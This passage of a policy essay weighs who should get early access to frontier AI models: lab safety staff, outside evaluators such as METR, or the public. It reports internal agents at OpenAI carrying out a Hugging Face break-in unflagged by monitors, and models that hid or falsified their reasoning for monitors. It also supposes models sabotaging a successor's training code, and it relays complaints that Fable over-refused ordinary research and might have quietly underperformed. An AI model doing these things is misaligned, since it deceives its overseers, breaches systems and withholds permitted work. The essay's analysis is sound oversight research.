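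The main reply is that a law should require the wait, which would set every American lab back about equally. The law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, but the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would slow them too, because they would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal. This is plausible for a company that relies on copying, but less so for one that can make progress without it.

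Amodei also thinks one company can influence the others. He writes that job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in it. This is his account of his own company's influence, and a rule that slows research is harder to copy than most. Still, Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on news of its announcement, though this is weak evidence of how investors would react to 90 days.

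Häggström rejects the whole calculation. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. This won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is much lower, so the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Telling safety work from capability work

A rule that lets safety staff use a model while developers wait requires someone to distinguish safety work from development work. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find this very difficult. The company knows far more about its research than they do, and most projects will probably mix the two. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A lab could call such work safety research and continue it while developers are supposed to be waiting.

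annawang's rule largely avoids the problem, since testing a finished checkpoint is easier to recognise than safety research. But it does so by denying overseers the use of the model as a tool. The same trade-off runs through all the proposals, because the more kinds of safety work a rule allows, the more room it leaves for evasion.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies use the computing power reserved for safety however they like, provided they publish the code and results. A company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The requirement might start at 5% of a company's computing power, low enough to be harmless even if the company used it all for capability research, and rise to 25% if the policy seemed to be working. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and could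 ask auditors for further exceptions.

The group admits that too much openness would make the research less useful, because companies would avoid running experiments on the systems they use. Openness suits security work even less. A team that has used a new model to find 500 holes in its company's defences can't publish them until it has closed them, and it may never want to publish how its monitors work. Auditors would probably have to inspect security teams' work in private.

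### Box-ticking, status and a stake in the model

A fixed number of days is easy to check, but a lab can let the days pass without learning much. It could file a hash, run the same tests as last time and open the model to everyone on day 11. annawang's outline allows for a wait that ends when the developer meets some condition, which would give testers more power but also give the company a reason to press them for a quick pass. The AI Futures Project expects the same pressure on any system that relies on outside experts to judge risk, and Lifland now thinks basing the pace of AI on such judgments is the wrong approach for the moment. A minimum number of days combined with a real power to extend it seems better than either alone.

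Giving safety staff first use may also draw ambitious researchers to the safety team, because early access to the world's best model is a valuable perk. That could be good for safety if they stay. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. If access depended on job title, these people could use a new model while others waited, then take what they learned back to their old teams. A rule based on tasks would be harder to exploit, but someone would have to check the tasks.

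Safety staff might also grow attached to the model. A researcher whose project depends on it has a reason to hope it passes its tests, and might hesitate to recommend withdrawing it. Withdrawal can disrupt safety work, as OpenAI's September pause showed by taking its strongest models away from that work too. A lab could reduce the conflict by having one group use the model and another decide whether it is fit for use, and by letting an outside auditor see the evidence.

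## The case for giving outside evaluators the same access as lab staff

Many safety researchers work outside the labs, so they don't benefit when a lab gives its own safety staff a new model on the first day. In June 2026, Cleo Nardo argued in *Model access for third-parties* that closing this gap should be one of the outside safety community's top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. Nardo calls the goal model access parity, and considers it roughly met if outside researchers would rather work 20% faster with their current model than get the lab's internal one.

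Nardo expects outside groups to have billions of dollars to spend during the transition to superintelligence, much of it from philanthropists. AI labour looks like the most promising use of this money, but these groups can buy only the models that labs will sell them. If those models are three to six months behind the best internal ones while progress is speeding up, Nardo thinks equal access might be more valuable than having ten times as many staff. That figure depends on a very uncertain forecast of how much AI will speed up research. A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on any forecast, because the more of its work an organisation gives to AI, the more it loses by having an older model.

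Nardo's list of outsiders is deliberately long. It includes evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, forecasters, academic labs, safety funders, researchers who develop safety methods for labs to adopt, and engineers working on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Nardo leaves open whether three to five of these organisations would account for most of the benefit. The list excludes rival AI companies, which have their own models, and the general public, whose access Nardo treats as a separate question.

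The case seems strongest for auditors. An auditor has to keep up with one company, so having a worse model than that company's own engineers is a direct handicap. A grantmaker choosing between proposals would also like the best model, but could probably wait a few weeks for it.

### Five ways to fall behind

The most serious gap Nardo describes arises when a lab never releases a model. In late June, the strongest models weren't for sale, and Nardo gave roughly a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. A commenter doubted this because AI companies need better products to keep their revenue growing. Nardo replied that they could instead sell existing models to more customers, give investors private demonstrations or take government money. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so that scenario hasn't happened yet. Nardo worries more about models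 that are better than people at AI research, which labs would have much more reason to keep to themselves.

The second reason for equal access is that outsiders have to wait for new models. Before Mythos, waiting a few weeks put them at little disadvantage because each model was only slightly better than the last. Nardo expects waits to grow as governments get more involved in release decisions and stronger models need more vetting, though labs that need revenue will push for shorter waits. The same wait also leaves outsiders further behind if models improve faster.

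The third factor is safeguards, which Nardo didn't expect to matter much. Labs could check who their customers are and relax the filters for those they trust. They may also keep some filters on for their own staff, in case an employee or the model itself acts maliciously.

Price and usage limits come fourth. Nardo expects the best models to get more expensive because they will need more chips, and labs will have other profitable uses for those chips. Outsiders might still be able to afford the models if labs sold to them without a markup. A philanthropist who plans to spend heavily on AI labour could invest in computing companies now, so that their funds grow as prices rise. This could help a group backed by a large foundation, but not a university researcher with a small grant.

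The last gap is in elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through fine-tuning or the software around it. A model a lab has tuned for its own work might do worse at policy or conceptual research. Access to fine-tuning probably wouldn't fix that, so Nardo suggests outsiders write tests of the work they care about and ask labs to train on them.

### Greenblatt's reasons

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Nardo and added a reason aimed at people inside the labs. Someone who works on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind should expect some other company to be ahead when safety work matters most. If each of the three were equally likely to lead, two of their three safety teams would be outside the leading company, along with everyone at the independent organisations. Greenblatt therefore expects most good safety labour to be outside the leading company. If outsiders had the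 same access as lab staff, a safety researcher at a trailing lab could leave and still work with an excellent model.

People at the leading company might not have access to its best model either. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that the company would restrict the model to a shrinking group of employees, possibly in secret. He would rather argue for broad access now than wait until a few people control it.

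Greenblatt also thinks access for outsiders will get easier to provide. A lab that lets outsiders fine-tune a model has to stop them from misusing it or learning the lab's trade secrets. But the lab needs much the same protection against a dishonest employee, or a hacker using an employee's account, and will want to rely less on trust as it grows. He thinks a lab could give access to one outsider for every five employees who have it without adding much risk.

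The security risk of giving outside evaluators access depends on where they work. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, someone systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. A small nonprofit may be easier to break into than an AI company, so giving access to a fifth as many outside evaluators as lab staff could add more than a fifth as much risk. Having the evaluators work on the lab's premises and computers avoids much of that risk.

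### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, some of the complaints about Fable 5 concerned its filters on AI research. One researcher found Fable unusable for any pretraining work (the first and largest stage of training a model), even on toy models. Unusual network designs also seemed to trigger refusals. The researcher suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors more than it was protecting the public, and stopped using Fable for such work, fearing it might quietly do a worse job instead of refusing.

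Another researcher had spent about two million tokens (words or parts of words) on interpretability work with small models, including one with an unusual design, and had no trouble. The two compared their experiences and suspected that the first person's refusals came from switching to Fable partway through a long conversation with an older model. If so, starting a new conversation would have solved the problem.

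Fable also refused work that was neither hacking nor AI engineering. A strategy researcher at Forethought, who mostly reviewed documents and thought through arguments, was blocked "reasonably often" over about five days. Two people were blocked when they asked about a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain gets too little training for its size. Someone who tried to reproduce this was blocked when Fable began to write about spiking neural networks, which imitate brain cells more closely than most AI does. A filter meant for dangerous biology may have caused the block. The same subject was not blocked in Claude Code.

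Some of these refusals were probably mistakes by a crude filter, which Anthropic could correct without giving safety researchers special status. The block on pretraining looks more deliberate. Filtering by subject can't easily separate a safety researcher training a toy model from a competitor trying out an idea, so an exemption would have to depend on who is asking.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had schemes like this for cybersecurity that let outside organisations apply for relief from the filters. A commenter who listed them knew of no equivalent for AI research. The agreements both companies made in the autumn are with particular evaluators, so they do not cover a researcher at Forethought or a university.

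The debate then turned to whether evaluators should disclose what access they have. A METR employee said METR had publicly discussed its access only for models whose evaluations it had published. The employee guessed that if a lab refused METR something important, it would complain privately until the model came out and then describe the problem in its report, and that it would go to the government if poor access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe. One commenter defended METR's silence because news of special access might attract hackers and lead other groups to pester the labs for the same access. Another thought it would be very bad if evaluators had agreed not to raise such problems.

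The critics have the stronger argument. Hackers already know that METR handles unreleased models, and labs can easily turn down a few more requests. If nobody knows what access METR has, other organisations can't ask for the same, and readers can't tell how much its tests are worth.

### What Europe asks for, and how long testers get

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but the code is vague about what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

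| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read its answers and reasoning; try checkpoints and a helpful-only version; switch filters off | Which dangerous subjects were in the training data, the model's standing instructions, and its safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it picks its words and see how likely it thought each one | How the company ran its own tests, and how it sets up the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
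| AL3 | Examine and alter its internals, and train it towards goals of their own choosing | The make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access makes a model's hidden behaviours and abilities easier to find. An evaluator who can only ask questions will try just a tiny part of what users might type, and could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. With deeper access, evaluators can train the model further, which can bring out abilities it didn't show before. They can also see the probability of each word, which gives more precise results from fewer attempts. But deeper access gives a dishonest evaluator more to steal, such as details of the model's design.

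The code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though this is their own reading, not an official one. They thought labs could already offer AL2 without much danger. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3 on a closed model.

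All three levels are for studying a model. The code also asks for adequate resources, including computing power and engineering support, and Nardo reads this as including a strong model to use as a tool. That reading is a stretch today, but it will look more natural if AI ends up doing most of the engineering.

In practice, testers have often had much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found in Anthropic's system cards that outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Sonnet 4.5. More recently, METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and could see the model's reasoning. That is an improvement, but it is still half the time in the code.

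An evaluator with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems. Designing a new test, or working out why an old one failed, tends to take longer. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final wording.

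A longer test can delay a release, and the model may change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to the version people get. Nardo suggests that evaluators who can't get more time should ask for better tools, because a strong model could help them write tests and read the results faster. This is a good practical reason to let evaluators work with a new model as well as test it. Working faster doesn't help them find misbehaviour that appears only after days of use.

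### What outsiders got in 2026

In the broadest trial, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and looked at the risk that AI agents inside the companies might pursue goals of their own. The companies provided the models for that assessment, not for METR's researchers to use every day. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

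METR's next large project was a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

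METR used AI on this project but didn't test Anthropic's newest models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased ones. METR had their benchmark scores and could question the researchers who understood them. For this kind of oversight, documents and candid staff were more useful than the model itself. An outside group could get every model on the same day as employees and still be unable to tell how fast the company is moving.

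Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

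Partway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have been especially valuable because outsiders had found it hard to tell what became of OpenAI's earlier promise of 20% of its computing power for safety. An evaluator whose access can be narrowed by the company during an investigation has far less access than an employee, let alone a regulator.

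Even so, the access gave the public information it couldn't have got otherwise. Anthropic shared the private version of its August risk report and other confidential data with METR. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Brinsa adds that in the private report, Anthropic was less sure than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, a difference that only someone who had read both could have noticed.

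While that project was still under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes it as "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can still require some redactions.

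This comes closest to what Nardo asked for. If Anthropic's risk team works with unreleased models, the six evaluators presumably can too. But they are there to assess Anthropic, and the arrangement doesn't give METR's other researchers access to Anthropic's best internal model. METR says on its website that AI companies have provided access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, but it doesn't specify which models are included.

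OpenAI's pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in November, is also mainly for studying OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has rules for what the four groups can publish. They would need separate permission to use its strongest models for their own research. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which requires access to a model's internals, so the pilot may give more of that access than any arrangement Charnock and colleagues knew of in January.

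In an earlier exercise, a few outsiders from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for holes in the monitoring of its internal agents, and found several. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An evaluator whose access ends with the project can find a fault but can't see whether the company fixed it, which is a good argument for a permanent team.

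### How outsiders could secure access

Nardo lists several possible remedies and isn't very happy with any of them. The simplest is to persuade people who work at the labs. Outsiders who already have special access mostly got it through individual employees or small teams, and a safety group can argue that its work is useful to the company. But employees may pass on promises from their managers that the company later breaks. Each deal must also be negotiated separately, which might take months when there are only months left.

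A lab could instead publish a policy on who gets access and on what terms. It could still change the policy, but it would have to do so publicly, so outsiders could see when their position got worse. Staff would also have a default to follow for each new model. Nardo worries that labs would choose a policy that is easy to defend over one that does the most good. A company can justify giving access to accredited auditors more easily than to "people who are trying to make the future go well". Publishing a policy is still probably the best place to start, because it requires little of a lab and would have answered most of the questions that people were asking about METR in June.

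Greenblatt proposes creating a class of pseudo-employees who would work among a company's staff but own no shares in the company and keep some distance from it. Nardo imagines them having a company laptop, access to internal messages and the same models as regular staff. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic are already close to this. People in this role use the lab's own computers, so the lab doesn't have to trust another organisation's security.

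Nardo guesses that a lab might accept pseudo-employees up to about 5% of its workforce, which would be 250 people at a company with 5,000 staff. Each could probably work at only one lab and would have to sign a strict confidentiality agreement. These terms suit auditors much better than academics, who need to publish their research.

The most aggressive proposal is for outsiders to buy a data centre, perhaps for a billion dollars, and rent it to a lab on condition that the lab gives them access to its best internal models. Nardo thinks this would last longer than a promise, because a lab that broke the deal would lose computing power it needs. The outsiders might have to own the chips and employ their own guards, since a supplier could break a rental contract. If a government barred the lab from sharing its models, the outsiders would not get access, but they could still run experiments in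 the data centre or rent it to someone else.

An evaluator shouldn't own the data centre, because it would then depend on rent from a company it was supposed to judge. That is about as bad as taking a fee from the company. A foundation could own the data centre instead and negotiate for many groups at once.

Outsiders could also improve their security before anyone asks them to. Senior lab employees told Nardo this was the best option. Nardo is less keen, because it is hard to predict what labs or governments will ask for. Project Glasswing, for example, didn't choose its members for their security. But after the attacks on METR, better security seems worth having whether or not it leads to access.

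### Goodwill and independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisor home, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR works in a research centre that also houses some lab staff, and it acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, the kind of ties that might require an accountant to turn down a job.

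The November assessment supports part of this criticism. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It did criticise them, and it disclosed the job offer, so it evidently isn't a mouthpiece. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work, and a less scrupulous evaluator could keep that permission by being less candid.

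Equal access would add another kind of dependence. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that does most of its research with Claude, at a level of access that only Anthropic can grant, depends on Anthropic operationally. It could lose months of work if it lost that access. Studying a model is less of a problem than relying on it as a research tool, because an evaluator that can no longer study one company's model can still continue its other work.

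It would help if the leading labs agreed, as Nardo suggests, to give METR their best internal models, so that it could audit one company with another's model. Evaluators auditing Anthropic might then use an OpenAI model to analyse Anthropic's data, and neither company alone could cripple METR. Each lab would want assurances that its secrets weren't reaching a competitor through the other's model. A secure computer on the audited company's premises might solve this serious problem.

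A legal right to access would be even stronger, because it wouldn't depend on the labs agreeing. The European code already partly provides this for testing. No comparable rule covers working access, and governments might be reluctant to make companies give their critics a valuable tool.

Groups that oppose the labs can't rely on goodwill for access. An organisation collecting evidence that a company is reckless can't expect the company to lend it a better model, and Nardo admits that friendly persuasion won't work there. Nardo suggests judging whether a lab has released a model widely by whether PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, could use it. A group like that will probably get the best models only when everyone else can buy them too.

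## The case for releasing to the public instead of to a chosen few

Even if every serious evaluator had the same models as lab staff, almost everyone else would still have to wait. Some people want AI companies to release their best models to the public, or at least to stop building on models the public can't use. They are wary of giving any group special access, even safety staff.

### Patel's amendment

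Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and technology, published his proposal two days after Amodei's essay on a waiting period. He liked the idea of a wait but wanted to add the condition that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

A company might withhold a model because a determined user could trick it into helping with a biological weapon and the company's monitors could miss it. Patel thinks that company should be far more worried about letting the model develop the next generation of AI. He compares keeping the model in-house for that work to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

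He then claims that safe self-improvement requires a company to solve every problem that a safe release does, plus others. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doesn't trust them to catch a group of agents that poisons future models' training data or leaves holes in their sandboxes. He considers the second failure worse because the next model will be able to do everything the current one can, and more.

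Patel also expects companies to release less as AI improves. Preparing a model for customers takes work that AI research doesn't need, such as building classifiers, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and teaching the model to design slides. Releases may provoke the public or the government once models start to replace office workers. A company that expects to make a fortune from superintelligence also has less reason to care about sales of its current model.

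AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes a passage in which Patel supports this with a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, about a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. An investor's estimates could be well off, but they describe the trend Patel fears. His rule would counter that trend, because a company would have to release a new model before using it for research.

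Patel allows several exceptions. A lab wouldn't have to release every model, or release any model as soon as training ended. It could take time to make the model honest and to build safeguards against its use for weapons or cyberattacks. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to build their next model while its American maker was still waiting to do the same. The internal version could differ from the public one, so Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research once Fable, its public counterpart, had been out for the required time.

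### Rules without the 90 days

In late November, Brinton had proposed a similar rule that would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development. It has no 90-day wait, so a lab could use a model on the day of its release. But Patel's rule covers only work on a successor, while Brinton's covers all research and development, so read literally, it would make safety researchers wait for the release too.

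Brinton hopes that if AI progress explodes, the public will at least be able to watch. He also thinks the lag between internal and public models makes companies race harder. He accepts that his rule wouldn't slow AI down enough by itself. Its attractions are that it is clear, wouldn't badly hurt the labs' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader case for openness in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he meant AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. He expected that the first company to build it would keep it secret for months while using it to develop even stronger systems. To prevent this, he wanted companies to promise to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally,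 for red-teaming and alignment research. Companies would also publish their safety case and let employees criticise it publicly without permission. They would keep the weights private so that terrorists couldn't get them.

Kokotajlo has also proposed a simpler and much stricter mandate, under which the public must have access to any model that any employee can use. The public would get access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. The mandate would cover every use within the lab, including spreadsheet work in the finance department. It would make a burst of progress very hard to hide, but strangers could misuse each new model as soon as the lab's staff had it.

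### What a small circle misses

Kokotajlo expects that in a secret project, only a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy. If there were 40, his 10,000 outsiders would outnumber them 250 to 1. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The upper end seems too high, since most outsiders would work part-time and many would find the same faults. But people also discover problems by using a model in ways its testers hadn't considered, as OpenAI's staff did with its long-running model. A large group will try more of these uses.

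In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR describes the limits of having only a small group work on the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to design its questions around an argument it already had in mind, and each one needed an obvious connection to misalignment. The evaluators couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material, and new considerations quickly came up once they could talk to more of their peers. This is good evidence that a small group misses things, because Cotra helped run the project and is criticising the conditions of her own work.

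Cotra would like something much more open than a public release. Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which proposes an arms control deal between the United States and China, outsiders could see almost everything an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. Nobody, including the researchers, could access the weights. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find faults, could then check each other's work. But Cotra admits that this would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. She expects to have to settle for something based on outside audits.

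The Hugging Face break-in also shows that people outside OpenAI can notice what the company misses. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, days before OpenAI revealed its part in it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing, according to Gioino. But Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim, not because it had access to the model, so the case is better evidence for disclosing incidents publicly than for releasing models publicly.

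### Power and incentives inside a lab

Kokotajlo would worry about secrecy even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted, because they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse it. For example, they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions they made while developing AGI and ask their AI how to avoid it. Giving safety staff first use would slightly enlarge the group with access but still exclude the public at first.

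Public release would only partly fix this. A customer with the same model as the lab but a thousandth of its computing power would still be far behind. Cotra also worries about secret loyalties, where a company trains its AI to serve someone's interests without telling the governments and armies that rely on it. Ordinary users would be unlikely to discover such a loyalty by talking to the model, especially if it appeared only in rare situations. But they would at least know roughly what AI could do, which would make it harder for a few people to surprise everyone else.

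Insiders may also underestimate risks. Kokotajlo thinks a project's leaders would be motivated to believe they hadn't been taking huge risks. Safety staff have salaries, shares and friendships to lose, and their managers can overrule them. At the September briefing, Chan said of the labs that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models".

This concern applies more to executives than to their staff, some of whom are among the companies' harshest critics. There are also remedies short of public release, such as the cool-off periods in OpenAI's rules for outside assessors.

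### Staff who think their models can't be released

Some employees doubt that their companies will ever be able to release their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from 24 November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and in internal tests they were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

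Employees were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Several said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean anything from a few dozen people to most of the research staff. But their main worry fits Patel's argument. If a model deceives its makers, keeping it inside the company keeps malicious customers away from it but doesn't stop the deception. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed with the basic point and told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

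Patel's rule wouldn't force a company to release such a model. The company could keep it private and develop the next one with help only from older models that the public already had. Employees who want training to stop would therefore get much less than they hope for. The company could also keep using the private model for other work. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, which Patel's rule would have allowed but Kokotajlo's strict mandate would not.

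### Are misuse and misbehaviour the same problem?

Patel's subset claim combines the danger that a model will help a stranger who wants to do harm with the danger that it will do something harmful nobody asked for. A company that is good at preventing one may be bad at preventing the other.

The subset claim isn't strictly true. No company should sell a helpful-only model that will tell anyone who asks how to make a nerve agent. But a few dozen known employees might still use that model under supervision with little danger, because none of them wants to make a nerve agent.

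A safeguard can be too weak for the public and still be adequate for a small, well-run team. Patel could reply that a lab may have a dishonest employee, or that a hacker could steal someone's account. This makes the two settings more alike, but the public would still make far more attempts. Suppose a safeguard stops all but one in 10,000 dangerous requests. If strangers make a million of them, about 100 get through. If a rogue employee makes 100, there is only about a 1% chance that even one does.

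A model can also be safe for customers and dangerous in the lab. It might refuse every request for a weapon, then plant a subtle flaw in its successor's training code. Customers would never see this because they don't use the model to work on that code. This supports Patel's view that self-improvement is the harder case, but it also means that a successful release can't show that a model is ready for self-improvement.

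How much the two problems overlap depends on the kind of harm. The overlap is large for hacking, since by OpenAI's account the protections meant for customers would also have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. It is probably small for sabotage of AI research, since a classifier built to detect questions about viruses won't flag poisoned training data. Monitoring a model's reasoning could help with both, unless the model has learned to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

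AdamYedidia restates Patel's argument without the subset claim, saying that a lab should take the smaller risk before the larger one. This works for anyone who thinks, as Patel does, that self-improvement is the most dangerous thing people will ever do. Someone who is more afraid of an engineered pandemic could reasonably want the opposite order, because a lab can shut down its own agents but can't take back instructions it has given to a stranger. But if a model secretly sabotages its successor and nobody notices in time, the damage might be just as hard to undo.

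Patel's argument therefore supports high standards for internal use more strongly than it supports requiring labs to release their models. To check whether monitors can catch sabotage, a regulator could have a red team attempt it inside the lab. That would be a more direct test than a public release, which can only test similar problems.

### What 90 days in public would show

AdamYedidia found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted that 90 days without incident would be much evidence that a model was safe for self-improvement. Patel's own exceptions strengthen this doubt. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, customers can't find out how it behaves when doing that research. Customers would also be testing a safer setup than the lab uses if the lab runs Mythos with fewer safeguards than Fable has.

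Customers would still find many faults. Ones like GPT-6.1 Astra's would probably have drawn complaints within days. Whether or not customers found any faults, the public would also learn what the newest AI could do, which Patel considers valuable because it would make voters and governments pay attention.

A public model that refused to help with AI research would also be less useful to outside overseers, and a filter strict enough to stop a foreign lab would probably block more overseers than Fable's did. Exempting overseers from the filter would again give a chosen few access that the public lacks.

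The law would also have to define a release. A lab could charge so much for a model, or offer so little capacity, that hardly anyone used it. It could also release a much weaker version than the one its researchers had. Regulators would need to set a minimum level of availability and a maximum gap in capability between the public and internal versions, and companies would argue over both.

A release can also be interrupted. Fable 5 was off the market for part of 2026, and Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that their main products could be suspended with little notice. If a suspension came on day 80, the law would have to settle whether the count paused or restarted. Either way, an official who could suspend a product could also delay the lab's use of it in research.

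### What rivals would do with it

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make companies race harder, but he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening inside an American lab even if the American public doesn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

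That comparison is less convincing for competition between American companies, which probably can't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union did. A lab that learned of a competitor's breakthrough might redirect its whole staff towards copying it, and might also use the competitor's new model to do so.

The online essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* counts rivals' access to a lab's internal models as an advantage. A lab would gain less from using AI to improve AI if its rivals benefited too, so labs would slow down without a law requiring it, and none could get far ahead. With such access, safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could also have examined the research-only OpenAI model that led the Hugging Face attack.

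Patel's rule would have less of this effect, because he would let public models refuse to help with AI research. Those refusals may avoid speeding up the leader's rivals, including those in China, but they would also leave the leader further ahead.

### How long testers could go first

A lab has to test a model to release it responsibly, so most versions of this view allow testers a head start. Patel sets no limit on its length. The earlier example of a lab that finishes checkpoint C on 20 March shows how his rule could work alongside annawang's. Only testers can use C until 29 March, and other staff may then use it for work that doesn't help build a successor. If the company needs another three weeks to finish its safeguards, it releases C on 20 April. Developers can start using it to build the next model on 19 July.

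Under Patel's rule, safety staff could use C for bug-hunting or monitoring as soon as the testing period ended. They would have it three weeks before the public and more than three months before the people building the next model. This would give people who want overseers to go first most of what they are asking for, without the lab having to release anything untested.

Taken literally, Kokotajlo's strict mandate forbids even a day of private testing, because testers are employees. It would need an exception with a fixed limit on the number of testers and days. Otherwise, a lab could call half its staff testers and keep the model private for a year. Brinton's rule would also have to allow testing, but a safety researcher who used C to develop a better monitor might be breaking it.

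These views differ most over a model that never becomes safe enough to release. People who want overseers to get access first might let safety staff keep working with it indefinitely, since a powerful model could help them prepare for the next one. Under Kokotajlo's mandate, they would lose access once the exception for testing ran out. Patel would let them keep using it to secure the company's networks, but not to help train a better-behaved successor.

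## The case for keeping early access narrow and government-led

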